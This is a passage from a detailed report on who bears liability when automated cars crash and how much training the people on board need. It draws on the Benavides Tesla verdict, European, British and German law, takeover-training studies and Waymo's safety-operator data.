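In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company rather than compensate anyone. McGee had already settled with the claimants and was not a defendant, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

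The argument that the human should have intervened therefore reduced Tesla's share of the losses to a third but did not defeat the claim. It would probably have been more effective against a claim by McGee himself. Marquette Law School points out that most people who died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, and that in most American states a driver who bears 67% of the fault recovers nothing.

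In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The claimants answered in September that the jury had enough evidence to find that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about its safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November Tesla was still asking the court to set the verdict aside and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

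In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), four business groups defend the maker of Autopilot. They argue that everyone knew in 2019 that drivers had to monitor such systems and be ready to intervene, so ordinary buyers would not have expected the car to restrict where Autopilot worked, watch them with a camera, or brake for objects outside its lane. They also argue that braking for those objects would have caused false alarms, and that Florida law bars punitive damages against a maker that met industry standards.

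The brief's argument about braking is fairly strong, because needless braking can also cause crashes, and one of the claimants' own experts never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have worked. The brief is less convincing on restricting Autopilot to suitable roads. Tesla already instructed drivers in its manual to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, and the car could detect that it was on neither, since it applied the 45 mph limit. Still, a restriction might not have saved Benavides Leon, because McGee could have dropped his phone in any car, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

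### The EU's new product liability rules

European law makes it harder for a maker to blame the person in the car. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. The new directive treats software as a product and holds a maker liable for defects introduced by later updates that it controls.

Under Article 13, a maker's liability to the victim is not reduced when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. If a defective car injures a pedestrian after its driver negligently fails to brake, the maker owes the pedestrian the full amount and can then seek a contribution from the driver under national law. The driver's own compensation can still be reduced if he was partly at fault for his injuries.

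The maker may still argue that the car had no defect because a human was supposed to watch it. The directive weakens this argument, since courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. Under its explanatory recitals, that use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as when a machine user loses concentration. The vigilance experiments would be useful evidence, because a maker would struggle to call it unforeseeable that attention fades after half an hour. Watching a film while using driver assistance is harder to excuse, and national courts will have to decide how much inattention is reasonable.

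### When the insurer or keeper pays without fault

Britain has gone further by separating the victim's compensation from the question of who was at fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone injured, including the user-in-charge, even if the vehicle only partly caused the accident. The insurer can then claim against anyone else liable to the victim, such as the vehicle's maker or a software company. Clyde & Co's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 completes journey and receives Royal Assent* (2018) calls this the "single insurer" approach.

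No car yet qualifies for the scheme, which applies only while nobody is controlling the vehicle and nobody needs to monitor it. A crash like McGee's would therefore fall outside it, and the victims would have to prove fault in the usual way. If Parliament gave users-in-charge a monitoring duty, it would risk taking their cars out of the scheme as well.

A court can reduce the payment if the injured person was partly to blame. For this purpose it treats the vehicle's behaviour as the insurer's fault, so that it has something to weigh against the victim's. A pedestrian who ran out without looking and bears 25% of the blame would receive 75% of her losses. The Act has harsher exceptions for people who misuse the vehicle:

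- The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident was wholly due to his negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it was not appropriate.
- The policy may exclude or limit payment to an insured person whose injury results directly from software changes that he made, or knew about, and that the policy prohibits. The same applies if he failed to install an update that he knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

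When the software exception applies, the insurer still compensates other victims and may then recover the money from the insured person, as far as the policy allows.

Germany holds the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, responsible first. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper is liable for injuries from the vehicle's operation without proof of fault, unless an outside event such as a natural disaster caused the accident. The keeper must have insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. For accidents caused by automated driving, the Act doubles the limit on this liability to €10 million for all deaths and injuries in one event.

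Under section 18, the German driver is also liable unless she proves that she was not at fault. A driver who was lawfully reading when her car failed to detect a pedestrian and hit him could probably prove this, and the keeper's insurer would still have to pay him. If the crash injured her as well, she would be worse off than a British user-in-charge, because the keeper's liability without fault does not cover someone who was operating the vehicle. She would have to prove a defect or rely on her own accident insurance.

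Kommersant reports that under Russia's 2026 bill, the person who controlled the vehicle's movement at the time of the accident would have to pay by default, and that the owner would pay if there was no driver or nobody can identify one. The government dropped an earlier version that divided liability between the owner, maker, service centre, remote operator and others. 110km.ru instead says that the owner's insurance would pay first, with claims against the maker or others allowed afterwards. Parliament may have to clarify how these rules fit together.

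A rule based on control is simple, but its result can depend on which moment a court examines. In the Benavides crash, Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact. A court that looked only at the moment of impact would treat McGee as the person in control, even if he had been attentive and the car had been failing for the previous ten seconds. The same problem could arise with a Level 3 car that hands back control just before a crash.

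### One crash under two rules

Suppose an owner ignores a warning to clean snow off a sensor, and a software defect allows the car to start driving itself anyway. With the owner in the driver's seat, the car hits a pedestrian who did nothing wrong. Her losses are £1,000,000, and a court assigns 60% of the fault to the owner and 40% to the maker.

Under divided liability, the driver and the maker each pay only their own share, as in Benavides. In an insurer-pays-first system, the car's insurer pays the full amount and then recovers the maker's share from the maker.

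| Rule | Pedestrian receives | Occupant or his insurer bears | Maker bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided liability, occupant insured | £1,000,000 | £600,000 | £400,000 |
| Divided liability, occupant uninsured and without money | £400,000 | Nothing | £400,000 |
| Insurer pays first, occupant insured | £1,000,000, before any dispute with the maker | £600,000 | £400,000, repaid to the insurer |
| Insurer pays first, occupant uninsured and without money | Depends on other rules | Nothing | £400,000 or more |

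If the occupant has enough insurance, both rules leave the same parties with the same final cost. But under divided liability, the pedestrian has to prove a software defect to collect the last £400,000, and the maker can afford better experts than she can. Under insurer-pays-first, the insurer pays her and then takes on that dispute. Many American states, though, require only tens of thousands of dollars of cover per injured person, so most of a large claim may go unpaid even when the driver is insured.

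The insurer may decide that suing the maker is not worth the cost. If proving the defect would cost £300,000 and the insurer has a 70% chance of winning £400,000, it can expect to recover only £280,000, less than it would spend. The maker then pays nothing, and drivers pay for the defect through their premiums. An insurer with hundreds of similar claims could spread the cost of the investigation across them, so this is mainly a problem for rare defects.

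If the occupant has no insurance, the British scheme largely stops working. The 2018 Act makes an owner pay in the insurer's place only if the vehicle is exempt from compulsory insurance, as some public vehicles are, so the pedestrian would have to prove fault. English courts can usually order any one wrongdoer to pay for the whole injury, so she might collect £1,000,000 from the maker, which would then have a worthless claim for £600,000 against the occupant. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates victims of uninsured drivers and would probably help her because the occupant was negligent.

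The case is harder when the system fails without warning, because an occupant who was lawfully reading may not be liable for anything, and the Motor Insurers' Bureau may then have no driver's liability to cover. In 2022 the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission recommended that the government arrange compensation for victims of uninsured vehicles that were driving themselves.

### Poor training as a ground of liability

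An injured person may also claim that a company prepared the person on board badly. If the law requires only a licence, meeting that requirement does not necessarily protect the company, because English and American courts usually treat compliance with a legal minimum as evidence of reasonable care but not proof of it. If an employer puts someone with a licence and no other preparation in charge of an automated truck, a court could find that a careful employer would have done more.

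Causation is the main obstacle, since the claimant has to show that better training would probably have prevented the crash. This is plausible if the operator searched for the pedals or did not know that the car could hand back control. It is much harder to show if he stopped paying attention, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that training did not prevent automation bias. If a company cited that research in its defence, it would be admitting that it should not have relied on training to keep people attentive, which supports a claim that it should have supervised them better or designed the system differently.

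Lack of knowledge played no part in Uber's Tempe crash, so a claim based on poor training would have been weak, but one based on poor supervision would have been strong because the company rarely checked its recordings of operators. Any fleet that records its operators runs a similar risk if nobody watches the recordings.

Carmakers rarely meet the people who drive their cars, and the law has traditionally required them to provide warnings and instructions, not lessons. Even these can be inadequate. According to Stempel, the claim about warnings in Benavides survived partly because drivers might have had trouble finding information about Autopilot's risks in the touchscreen manual. Advertising can also undermine warnings, and the British government has proposed reserving terms such as "self-driving" for authorised vehicles, according to Mondaq's *The UK's automated vehicles (AV) regime is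 moving into its next phase* (2026).

Courts may expect more of the makers of connected cars, because these makers can see how each owner behaves. In Benavides, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida noted that Tesla had recorded McGee's misuse but did not "provide additional training, or significantly restrict his use of the feature". One of the claimants' experts believed that a longer lockout after each lapse would have prevented the crash, but Tesla called this opinion speculative. The verdict shows that a maker takes a risk if it collects evidence of 23 lapses and lets the driver continue as before, but it does not establish a duty to train drivers, because the claimants mainly attacked the design.

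A court could apply similar reasoning to a Level 3 car. If the maker's data showed that many owners responded slowly to transition demands, the maker could not easily argue that the next slow response was unforeseeable. The maker might have to offer practice, give longer warnings or limit the system for those owners.

### What recorded data can prove

These rules all depend on knowing whether the person or the system was driving. UN Regulation 157 requires an automated car to record when the system switches on or off, issues a transition demand, or starts an emergency or minimal risk manoeuvre. The recorded times need only be accurate to within a second. That is enough to establish whether a driver ignored a ten-second demand, but may not be enough to establish whether the car handed back control just before or just after a pedestrian appeared.

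Section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the car to store the time and place of each change of control, takeover request and technical fault. The keeper must arrange for the data to reach anyone who needs them for a claim over an accident. The keeper must normally delete the data after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

A record that the system was on does not prove that it was in full control. The driver of a Tesla that killed a 76-year-old woman in her Texas home had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. In Benavides, the parties had logs timed to the millisecond and agreed that Autopilot was still steering, but they disagreed about whether McGee, the driver, had disabled the automatic braking by pressing the accelerator.

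The maker often holds the best evidence, although it may also be the defendant. After a Tesla crashed in Naples, Florida, on 30 September 2026, killing a passenger, the company told the federal safety regulator that its data confirmed driver assistance was on. It withheld its description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was suitable for the system, according to UA.News' *Tesla підтвердила активність Autopilot або FSD під час смертельної ДТП у Флориді*. Marquette Law School reports suggestions at the Benavides trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash.

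To address this imbalance, the EU directive lets a claimant who presents a plausible case ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. Russia's bill would give insurers access to the vehicle's recorder, and Kommersant reports that an insurer could reclaim its payment from an owner who tried to hide the data. Mondaq describes insurers' access to data in Britain as one of the most significant issues still open.

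Vehicle data can settle a dispute about a takeover request because they show when the request was made and whether the driver responded. They are less useful under a monitoring duty, where the dispute is about what the driver was watching. In the Gardena case, for example, the data recorded a hand on the wheel but not what the driver was watching. Footage from a camera facing the driver would be better evidence, whether it showed that the driver was careless or attentive.

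## What training and practice would be enough

Whether better training would have prevented a crash depends on which ability the person on board lacked. The role requires four: knowing what the system cannot do, taking over when prompted, keeping watch if the law requires it, and handling the vehicle in an emergency. A person can have one without the others. For example, an owner may know exactly when her car will return control to her but not know how hard she can brake on a wet motorway.

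### Knowing the system's limits

Many buyers have only a manual to learn from, and some may not read it. *Is text-based user manual enough* (Chen, Guo and Ebnali, 2023) compared a written guide with a video and an interactive guide in a simulator study. Readers of the written guide scored lower than both other groups on strategic knowledge and lower than the video group on procedures. The interactive guide led to better takeovers. *Light Virtual Reality systems for the training of conditionally automated vehicle drivers* (2018) reports that people who practised in a simulator or a virtual-reality headset responded to takeover requests faster than people who read a manual. The simulator and headset groups took almost the same time (3.17 and 3.16 seconds), so the equipment may not need to be expensive.

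A course's emphasis also matters. In a 2024 study by DeGuzman and Donmez, cited in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people who learned about their own responsibility took over faster than people who learned a list of the system's limits. The list also made people less interested in using the automation. Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023), in *What does an Automated Vehicle class as a hazard*, tried using online videos to improve drivers' understanding of when to switch automation on. Such videos would be cheap to offer to every buyer.

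Instruction can therefore teach people what a system does, and interactive instruction seems to work better than text. But drivers who know the system's limits do not always act on them. In the Volvo test-track experiments, some of the drivers who crashed had received explicit instructions about the car's limits.

### Taking over on request

The RAC Foundation's *Taking back control* (2019) reports that, after the five-day commuting experiment in Nottingham, Gary Burnett called for new forms of training and for technology that checks whether a driver is ready. His group then developed a routine called CHAT, for "check, assess, takeover". When the car asks the driver to take over, she first checks herself, the mirrors, her blind spot and any hazards. She then assesses her position, the road and what she must do next, and only after that takes the controls. Its designers hoped the routine would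 become as automatic as "mirror, signal, manoeuvre", which British learner drivers memorise.

In *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020) tested the routine on 24 experienced drivers. Eleven spent 15 minutes on a narrated presentation about Level 3 automation and CHAT, and the other 13 spent 15 minutes reading a manual based on one for a car already on sale. All 24 then did a five-minute practice drive that included a takeover. In the main drive, the car drove itself for 10 minutes before giving 60 seconds' notice and then a 10-second countdown. As the notice began, another car appeared close behind.

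| Measure | CHAT group | Manual group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first look at the road after the notice | 7.3 seconds | 21.3 seconds |
| Average mirror checks in 10 minutes of automated driving | 37.8 | 15.8 |
| Average mirror checks between the notice and manual driving | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Drivers who saw the car behind | 10 of 11 | 3 of 13 |

The last result is the most persuasive, because the trained drivers noticed a danger that most of the others missed, whereas a course that tells people to check their mirrors can be expected to produce more mirror checks. Shaw and colleagues found no significant difference, however, in how the two groups drove after taking over, whether in steering, lane keeping, acceleration or how close they came to other vehicles. The researchers had expected the course to improve takeovers. They suggest that it may have made no difference because it taught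 no vehicle-handling skills and the takeover was easy.

The course also told drivers that they were responsible for the car throughout the journey and should keep track of the traffic while the car drove itself. That goes further than a duty to take over on request. Some of the benefit may have come from persuading drivers to look away less, although a British user-in-charge would be entitled to look away.

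Wang and colleagues separated instruction from practice more carefully. They recruited 48 drivers in China who had held a licence for less than a year, and put 16 in each of three groups. The baseline group learned only the basics of using the system. A second group also learned about the system's limits, distraction and the driver's legal responsibility. The third had the same lessons, then practised four takeovers in the simulator, with feedback on speed and accuracy after each. In the test, all drivers did mental tasks on a screen until the car gave them 6 or 10 seconds' notice of roadworks or dense fog.

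Both trained groups took over faster than the baseline group, by an average of 0.85 seconds (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.30) with lessons alone and 0.82 seconds (0.36 to 1.27) with lessons and practice. At the road's limit of 120 km/h, a car travels about 27 metres in that time. Adding practice did not make drivers any quicker, but those who had practised stayed 11 centimetres closer to the centre of the lane than the baseline group and found the takeover less demanding. The groups did not differ significantly in how hard they braked.

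Older trials also found benefits from training. Ebnali Harari, Hulme and colleagues (2019), in *How does training effect users’ attitudes and skills needed for highly automated driving*, divided 54 people equally among simulator training, video training and no training. Both kinds of training made takeovers faster and steadier, and the simulator group was better at judging whether a takeover was necessary. In *Impact of training and in-vehicle task performance on manual control recovery*, a study of 113 people in simulated emergencies, training shortened response times and reduced how many times drivers pressed the pedals.

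Drivers may be able to get much of this benefit from a few takeovers. *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020) compared four groups, including one that trained in a highly realistic virtual environment and one with no training. At first, the group with the realistic training kept its lane most steadily in the mile after a takeover request, but the other groups had caught up after the second critical takeover. An on-road study, *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, also found that drivers needed less time to resume driving as they gained experience. Practice on a quiet road with an instructor might therefore work about as well as a simulator for routine takeovers, though not for emergencies that are too dangerous to stage in traffic.

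Instruction and simulator practice both help people take over on request. None of these trials tested whether regular manual driving does.

### Keeping watch

In the Chinese trial, training also changed what drivers did before the car asked them to take over. Drivers who had practised spent 23 percentage points less time looking at the task screen than the baseline group and 13 points more looking at the road ahead, but they completed fewer of the tasks. Wang and colleagues report that training widened the area drivers scanned when they could pause the task at will, but not when new items kept arriving at a fixed pace. That result needs checking, because the differences they give between the three groups do not add up.

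Courses can also improve attention in ordinary driving. Wang and colleagues cite a field study of novice drivers in which those trained to keep their eyes on the road glanced inside the car for 2.5 seconds or more in 42% of scenarios, compared with 60% for a group given a placebo course. But all these drivers were either driving by hand or watching an automated system for only a few minutes, so the experiments do not show that training prevents attention from fading after half an hour, or after eight months without a failure.

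Letting trainees experience automation failures is probably the most useful thing a course can do. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained people to run a simulated industrial process with help from a system that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the system fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail. But they still did not check everything they should have, and some people in both groups followed a wrong diagnosis. A company could arrange similar failures on a closed track, but its operators would still need short monitoring periods and breaks on the road.

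### Handling an emergency

There is little evidence that any short course prepares ordinary drivers to brake hard or swerve after a takeover. Training did not meaningfully change the number of crashes in the trial by Ebnali Harari and colleagues. With 18 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit, but if crashes were common, they would have seen the effect of a course that prevented nearly all of them.

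Training in emergency manoeuvres can also make drivers overconfident. *Young drivers' overestimation of their own skill* (Gregersen, 1996) compared two ways of teaching learners to brake and avoid obstacles on a slippery surface. One group practised to become as skilful as possible, while the other learned how easily such manoeuvres go wrong. The groups ended up equally skilful, but the first group overestimated their skill. A driver who overestimates her ability to recover from a skid may drive faster on ice or follow other cars more closely.

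Simulators let airlines rehearse emergencies that would be too dangerous in a real aircraft, and since 2019 American airline pilots have had to practise recovering from a full stall in one. Rehearsal is less useful if pilots know what is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave 18 airline pilots familiar emergencies, first in the form they knew from training and then unexpectedly. The pilots responded well to the expected versions, but more slowly and less consistently to the unexpected ones. A driving course that always simulates a burst tyre at the same bend would probably have the same weakness.

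Regular manual driving is the best-supported way to preserve vehicle control, since recent practice predicted how precisely airline pilots flew. Nobody has tested how many hours a month would preserve a driver's skills, and quiet local trips would not give drivers practice at swerving on a motorway.

### Does the benefit last?

None of these takeover trials shows that the benefit of training lasted for months. Wang and colleagues tested people only immediately after training. Shaw and colleagues tested everyone in a single visit of about an hour and left retention to later research. The published summaries of the other trials report no follow-up test.

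CHAT is a particular concern because it is a procedure, the kind of skill that the pilots in Mengelkoch and colleagues' experiment forgot. A driver who takes over twice a day would get regular practice if she used it, but someone who uses the car's automation only for holidays could forget it between trips.

Longer trials are possible. In a study for the US road safety agency, Thomas and colleagues (2016) gave some of a group of more than 5,000 newly licensed Californian teenagers a short computer course on spotting hazards, then followed the whole group for a year. The course made no significant difference to crashes overall. Trained young men crashed about 24% less often than untrained ones, but young women did not benefit. The study covered ordinary driving, so it is weak evidence about automated cars, but it shows why a legislature should ask for crash records, or at least a delayed test,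 before accepting mirror checks on the day of training as proof that the training works.

### Standards for people who do it as a job

Companies that test automated vehicles already have to consider how to select and supervise test drivers, as well as how to train them. California's testing rules, which date from 2014, have required test drivers to have held a licence for three years with no more than one penalty point and no at-fault injury crash, and to have had no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. The company must teach them what the system can and cannot do, let them ride with an experienced test driver, and give them defensive-driving practice that includes recovering from hazardous situations. The rules list these subjects but let the company decide how many hours to spend on them.

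Three voluntary documents cover similar ground:

- SAE International's J3018 gives guidance on training test drivers and running road tests of prototype vehicles. It allows for simulators and closed courses in training.
- The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published guidance in 2019 on how companies should select, train and oversee test drivers.
- PAS 1884, from the British standards body BSI, is a guide to the competence and management of safety operators in trials, whether they sit in the vehicle or work remotely.

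Oversight matters at least as much as the syllabus. Uber gave its operator in Tempe three weeks of training but seldom checked her recordings. It later limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat, with a break after two. Those limits are much closer to what vigilance research suggests than the European rule for lorry drivers, which allows four and a half hours of driving before a 45-minute break. The lorry rule addresses fatigue, but attention can fade much sooner.

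Airlines go further by testing pilots repeatedly. European airline pilots take an operator's proficiency check every six months, and to carry passengers they must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. American airline pilots have the same 90-day minimum. In 2013 the American and European regulators also urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable.

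However, a minimum of three landings in 90 days does not guarantee precise flying. The long-haul captains in the Munich study landed about three times that often and were still less precise than colleagues who landed more. In Ebbatson's study, 22% of the pilots earned only a tolerable rating soon after passing their regular check. Landing minimums and regular checks seem to catch only pilots who are badly out of practice, and a legislature that copied these rules for drivers should expect the same result.

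Some railways build practice into the timetable. On London's Thameslink route, trains drive themselves under a driver's supervision only through the central section, and the driver operates them by hand elsewhere. London Underground has also scheduled manual running on lines where trains normally drive themselves, to keep its operators in practice. A train driver doesn't need to steer and usually has signals and automatic protection against collisions, so the amount of practice that suits a railway is a poor guide to how much a motorist needs. But the method transfers well, because employees practise during their normal work and don't have to remember to book separate lessons.

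### The dispute over ordinary motorists

In 2018 the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked whether drivers needed extra training on driver assistance. The consultation drew 178 responses, and the Commissions concluded that a new safety scheme for automated vehicles would have to deal with driver training. They did not decide whether this should mean compulsory lessons or a new test.

RoSPA (2019), the British accident-prevention charity, thought it premature to change the driving test while most drivers did not use the more advanced systems. It suggested voluntary training for now, perhaps with a discount from insurers, but doubted many people would sign up, since many new drivers already skip optional courses despite possible discounts. RoSPA also feared that newly qualified drivers would gain little experience in automated cars and cope badly when the car handed back control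 in an emergency. Together, these concerns make a fairly strong case against relying on voluntary training, because the drivers who need it most may be the least likely to sign up.

In its 2023 report *Self-driving vehicles*, the House of Commons Transport Committee warned that people would get less practice at driving while facing harder demands when they had to take over. It asked the government for a strategy that included possible changes to the driving test. When MPs debated the Automated Vehicles Bill in March 2024, the transport secretary, Mark Harper, was asked about the test and said that a user-in-charge would still need a full licence and the ability to resume control, according to Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [Lords] Debate*. Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat, wanted the discussion about driving tests to continue because the vehicles would have to match a careful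 and competent driver. Harper's answer relies on the disputed assumption that a licence shows someone can resume control.

Some governments rely on manufacturers instead. Wang and colleagues report that China issued guidelines in 2025 requiring carmakers to run training programmes for users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems. Britain's transport department has suggested demonstrations at the point of sale and lessons inside the car. These would reach more buyers than a voluntary course, though second-hand buyers and borrowers could still miss them. Hi-Drive (2025), a European research project, ran public courses on driver assistance at five sites in Germany, Spain, Slovenia and Belgium, and surveyed participants before and after. The courses show that motoring clubs can teach the subject, but survey answers are not enough to establish that participants drive more safely.

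A stricter option is a licence endorsement, meaning an extra entitlement that a driver must earn before using an automated system. British law has a precedent, because someone who passes the driving test in an automatic car may not drive a manual one. The objections to it are serious:

- **Cost.** Examiners are scarce. In December 2021 the British government abolished the separate test for towing a heavy trailer, partly to free examiners for lorry tests.
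- **Access.** Some of the people with most to gain from automation might find a new test hardest. One respondent told the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission that deaf drivers must not lose out because they cannot hear essential instructions. Simulators also make some people sick, especially older people.
- **Doubtful benefit.** Ker, Roberts and colleagues (2005) combined randomised trials of courses for licensed drivers in *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes*. The trained drivers had about 2% fewer crashes, which could have been chance.

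The last objection is the strongest, although those courses mostly tried to improve habits people already had. A takeover is a new task, and the trials suggest that beginners improve quickly. But it is unclear what an examiner should test. When Shaw and colleagues interviewed ten experienced drivers and driving instructors, none could name a specific new operating skill that automated cars would require.

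The value of a refresher course depends on how much it improves drivers' responses and how long the improvement lasts. The earlier example had a million owners of highly reliable cars, who together faced 11,400 emergencies a year and handled half of them badly. Suppose a £60 refresher every two years raised the share handled well from 50% to 60%. It would cost £30 million a year and prevent 1,140 badly handled emergencies, at about £26,000 each. That could be good value if many of those emergencies would have injured someone. If the benefit faded within a few weeks, nearly all the money would be wasted.

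### Two sample requirements

The table gives one possible rule for a commercial operator with a monitoring duty, such as the person in Colorado's automated truck, and one for a private owner who must take over only on request. "Evidence" means that an experiment gives the number some support, "precedent" means that another industry or company already uses it, and "judgement" means that it is a reasoned guess.

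| Requirement | Commercial operator | Private owner |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | Three weeks (precedent), with 20 simulated failures, half of them silent (judgement) | A 15-minute lesson and four practice takeovers with feedback (evidence, for same-day benefit only) |
| Longest watch | 30 minutes (evidence), then 10 minutes off watch (judgement); four hours a shift (precedent) | None, because there is no monitoring duty |
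| Practice | A simulator session every 90 days (precedent); five hours a month of driving by hand on similar roads (judgement) | One hour a month of motorway driving by hand, and one takeover using the full routine (judgement) |
| Test | Every six months (precedent), with failures the operator has not seen before; 9 of 10 handled safely (judgement) | A one-hour refresher every two years (precedent), including one simulated emergency (judgement) |
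| If it lapses | No supervising until the operator passes a retest; repeated breaches cost the company its permit (judgement) | The car will not start automated driving until the owner has practised; her ordinary licence is unaffected (judgement) |

The commercial operator could spend the 10 minutes off watch driving by hand. That would give an hour of manual driving in a four-hour shift, so five shifts would cover the monthly minimum. Driving by hand may not refresh attention as well as real rest, so a company that wanted to be sure could put two people in the cab. Either way, a truck on the road for eight hours would need at least two operators. That is expensive, but it is closer to the true cost of monitoring than paying one licensed person to sit in the cab all day.

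The private rule's two-year interval is based on the one for American private pilots, who must fly with an instructor every 24 months for a review of at least an hour in the air and an hour on the ground. The instructor signs the pilot's logbook when satisfied, and pilots cannot formally fail. A similar review for drivers would need fewer government examiners than a test. It would also be easier on nervous drivers, and instructors could adapt it for someone who is deaf or has limited movement.

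The car could count the hours and takeovers if it could identify the driver. Locking the automated system when an owner falls out of practice is awkward, because she then has to drive by hand. But she could choose the day she starts, perhaps with an instructor beside her, rather than having to take over ten seconds after an alert. If she no longer drives well enough to do that safely, she could not safely have taken over from the car either, and she needs a vehicle that never requires her to drive.

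### What training cannot repair

A monitoring duty can require more attention than people can sustain, and longer training does not change that. In the formula given earlier, suppose that someone watching a highly reliable car notices 30% of dangerous errors, acts in time on half of those, and responds correctly in half of the cases where she acts in time. She prevents 7.5% of the crashes (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5). If training made her handling perfect, she would prevent 15%. The other 85% would still happen because she would either miss the error or act too late.

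These figures are invented, but whatever the numbers are, better handling can prevent only the crashes that the person notices in time. Reaction times fell in the takeover trials, but most of the people tested had heard a request and had several seconds to respond. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not show whether better scanning helps with silent failures.

Training can teach people how the system works and how to take over smoothly, and it can probably restore some lost skill. If attentive, well-trained people would still miss the failure, the legislature has to change either the person's duty or the requirements for the vehicle. It could limit how long anyone watches the system, require the car to warn of more of its failures, or authorise only cars that can stop safely without help.

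## Whether a person on board makes the vehicle safer

In July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi in Austin, Texas, tried to drive over a railway crossing as a train approached. A Tesla employee in the car, whom the company calls a safety monitor, stopped it until the train had passed, according to a passenger's account in Hetzner's *'Elon is gambling'* (2025). Although people may watch automated systems poorly on average, this employee was attentive enough to intervene in time.

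There are other good arguments for requiring a person on board. People can handle events that no engineer planned for. If a police officer waves traffic across a petrol station forecourt to get it away from a burning lorry, most drivers understand at once, but the software may never have encountered anything similar. Also, nobody knows how often a new system fails until it has driven a long way. A fleet has to cover about 3 million km without a serious crash before anyone can be 95% confident that its rate is below one per million km. Until then, a person on board guards against failures whose frequency is unknown.

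These are strong reasons to put a human in early vehicles but weaker reasons to keep one there permanently, because people on board can also cause crashes.

### When the person does more good than harm

If all crashes are equally serious, the formula given earlier comes down to a simple test. A person on board makes the vehicle safer only when:

F × p > I × q

F is the number of failures that would cause a crash if no one intervened, and p is the share of them that the person notices and corrects in time. Clumsy responses to these failures lower p. I is the number of needless interventions, and q is the share of them that cause a crash.

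Suppose that over a million kilometres an automated vehicle has 10 dangerous failures, and the person on board prevents a crash in 30% of them. She also intervenes needlessly 50 times, and 2% of those interventions cause a crash. She therefore prevents three crashes and causes one. If engineers then reduce the number of dangerous failures to two and nothing else changes, she prevents 0.6 crashes and still causes one, so the vehicle would be safer without her. At these rates, she does more good than harm as long as she makes fewer than 15 needless interventions per dangerous failure (0.3 ÷ 0.02). The engineers' improvement raises that ratio from five to 25.

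These numbers are invented, and a better system would probably also change how the person behaves. Someone who has watched a car drive well for months may interfere less. If interventions (I) fell to 20, she would cause only 0.4 crashes and be useful again. But she would probably also check the car less, and if p fell to 0.1, she would prevent only 0.2 crashes. Severity also matters, since a collision with a train can kill everyone in the car, while a needless stop may only damage a bumper. If the crashes she prevents are twice as harmful as those she causes, she does slightly more good than harm (1.2 against 1) even with the better system in the first comparison.

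### What Waymo's test operators prevented

The most useful data come from Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles (9.8 million km) that the company's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. Whenever an operator switched off the automation, Waymo simulated what would have happened if it had stayed on, by giving the same software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings and letting it drive on for a few seconds. If the simulated car's path overlapped with someone else's, Waymo also modelled how that person would have reacted.

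The simulated car touched another vehicle or person in 29 cases, so the operators prevented about three contacts per million km. Nearly half were collisions at an angle, many of them after another driver turned across or into the car's path. Five of the 29 would probably have set off an airbag, and none was expected to cause life-threatening injuries.

The paper also lists 18 actual contacts, one of which happened during a further 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. Even if the operators could have prevented all the other 17, they stopped 29 of 46 contacts, or 63%. The true share was probably higher, because in 14 of the 18 another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, which an operator can do little to prevent.

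This is better than the vigilance experiments would suggest. The operators were professionals trained in monitoring, and they seem to have had plenty to do. More than 99.9% of disengagements (times the automation was switched off for any reason) led to no simulated contact. With 29 contacts, that implies over 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles on average. Some were routine, but a person who takes the wheel that often is reminded to pay attention more often than the owner of a car that fails once in several years.

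The simulations have weaknesses. Waymo supplied the data and built the models of human behaviour, and a small change in an assumed reaction time can turn a near miss into a contact. The results also describe software from 2019.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

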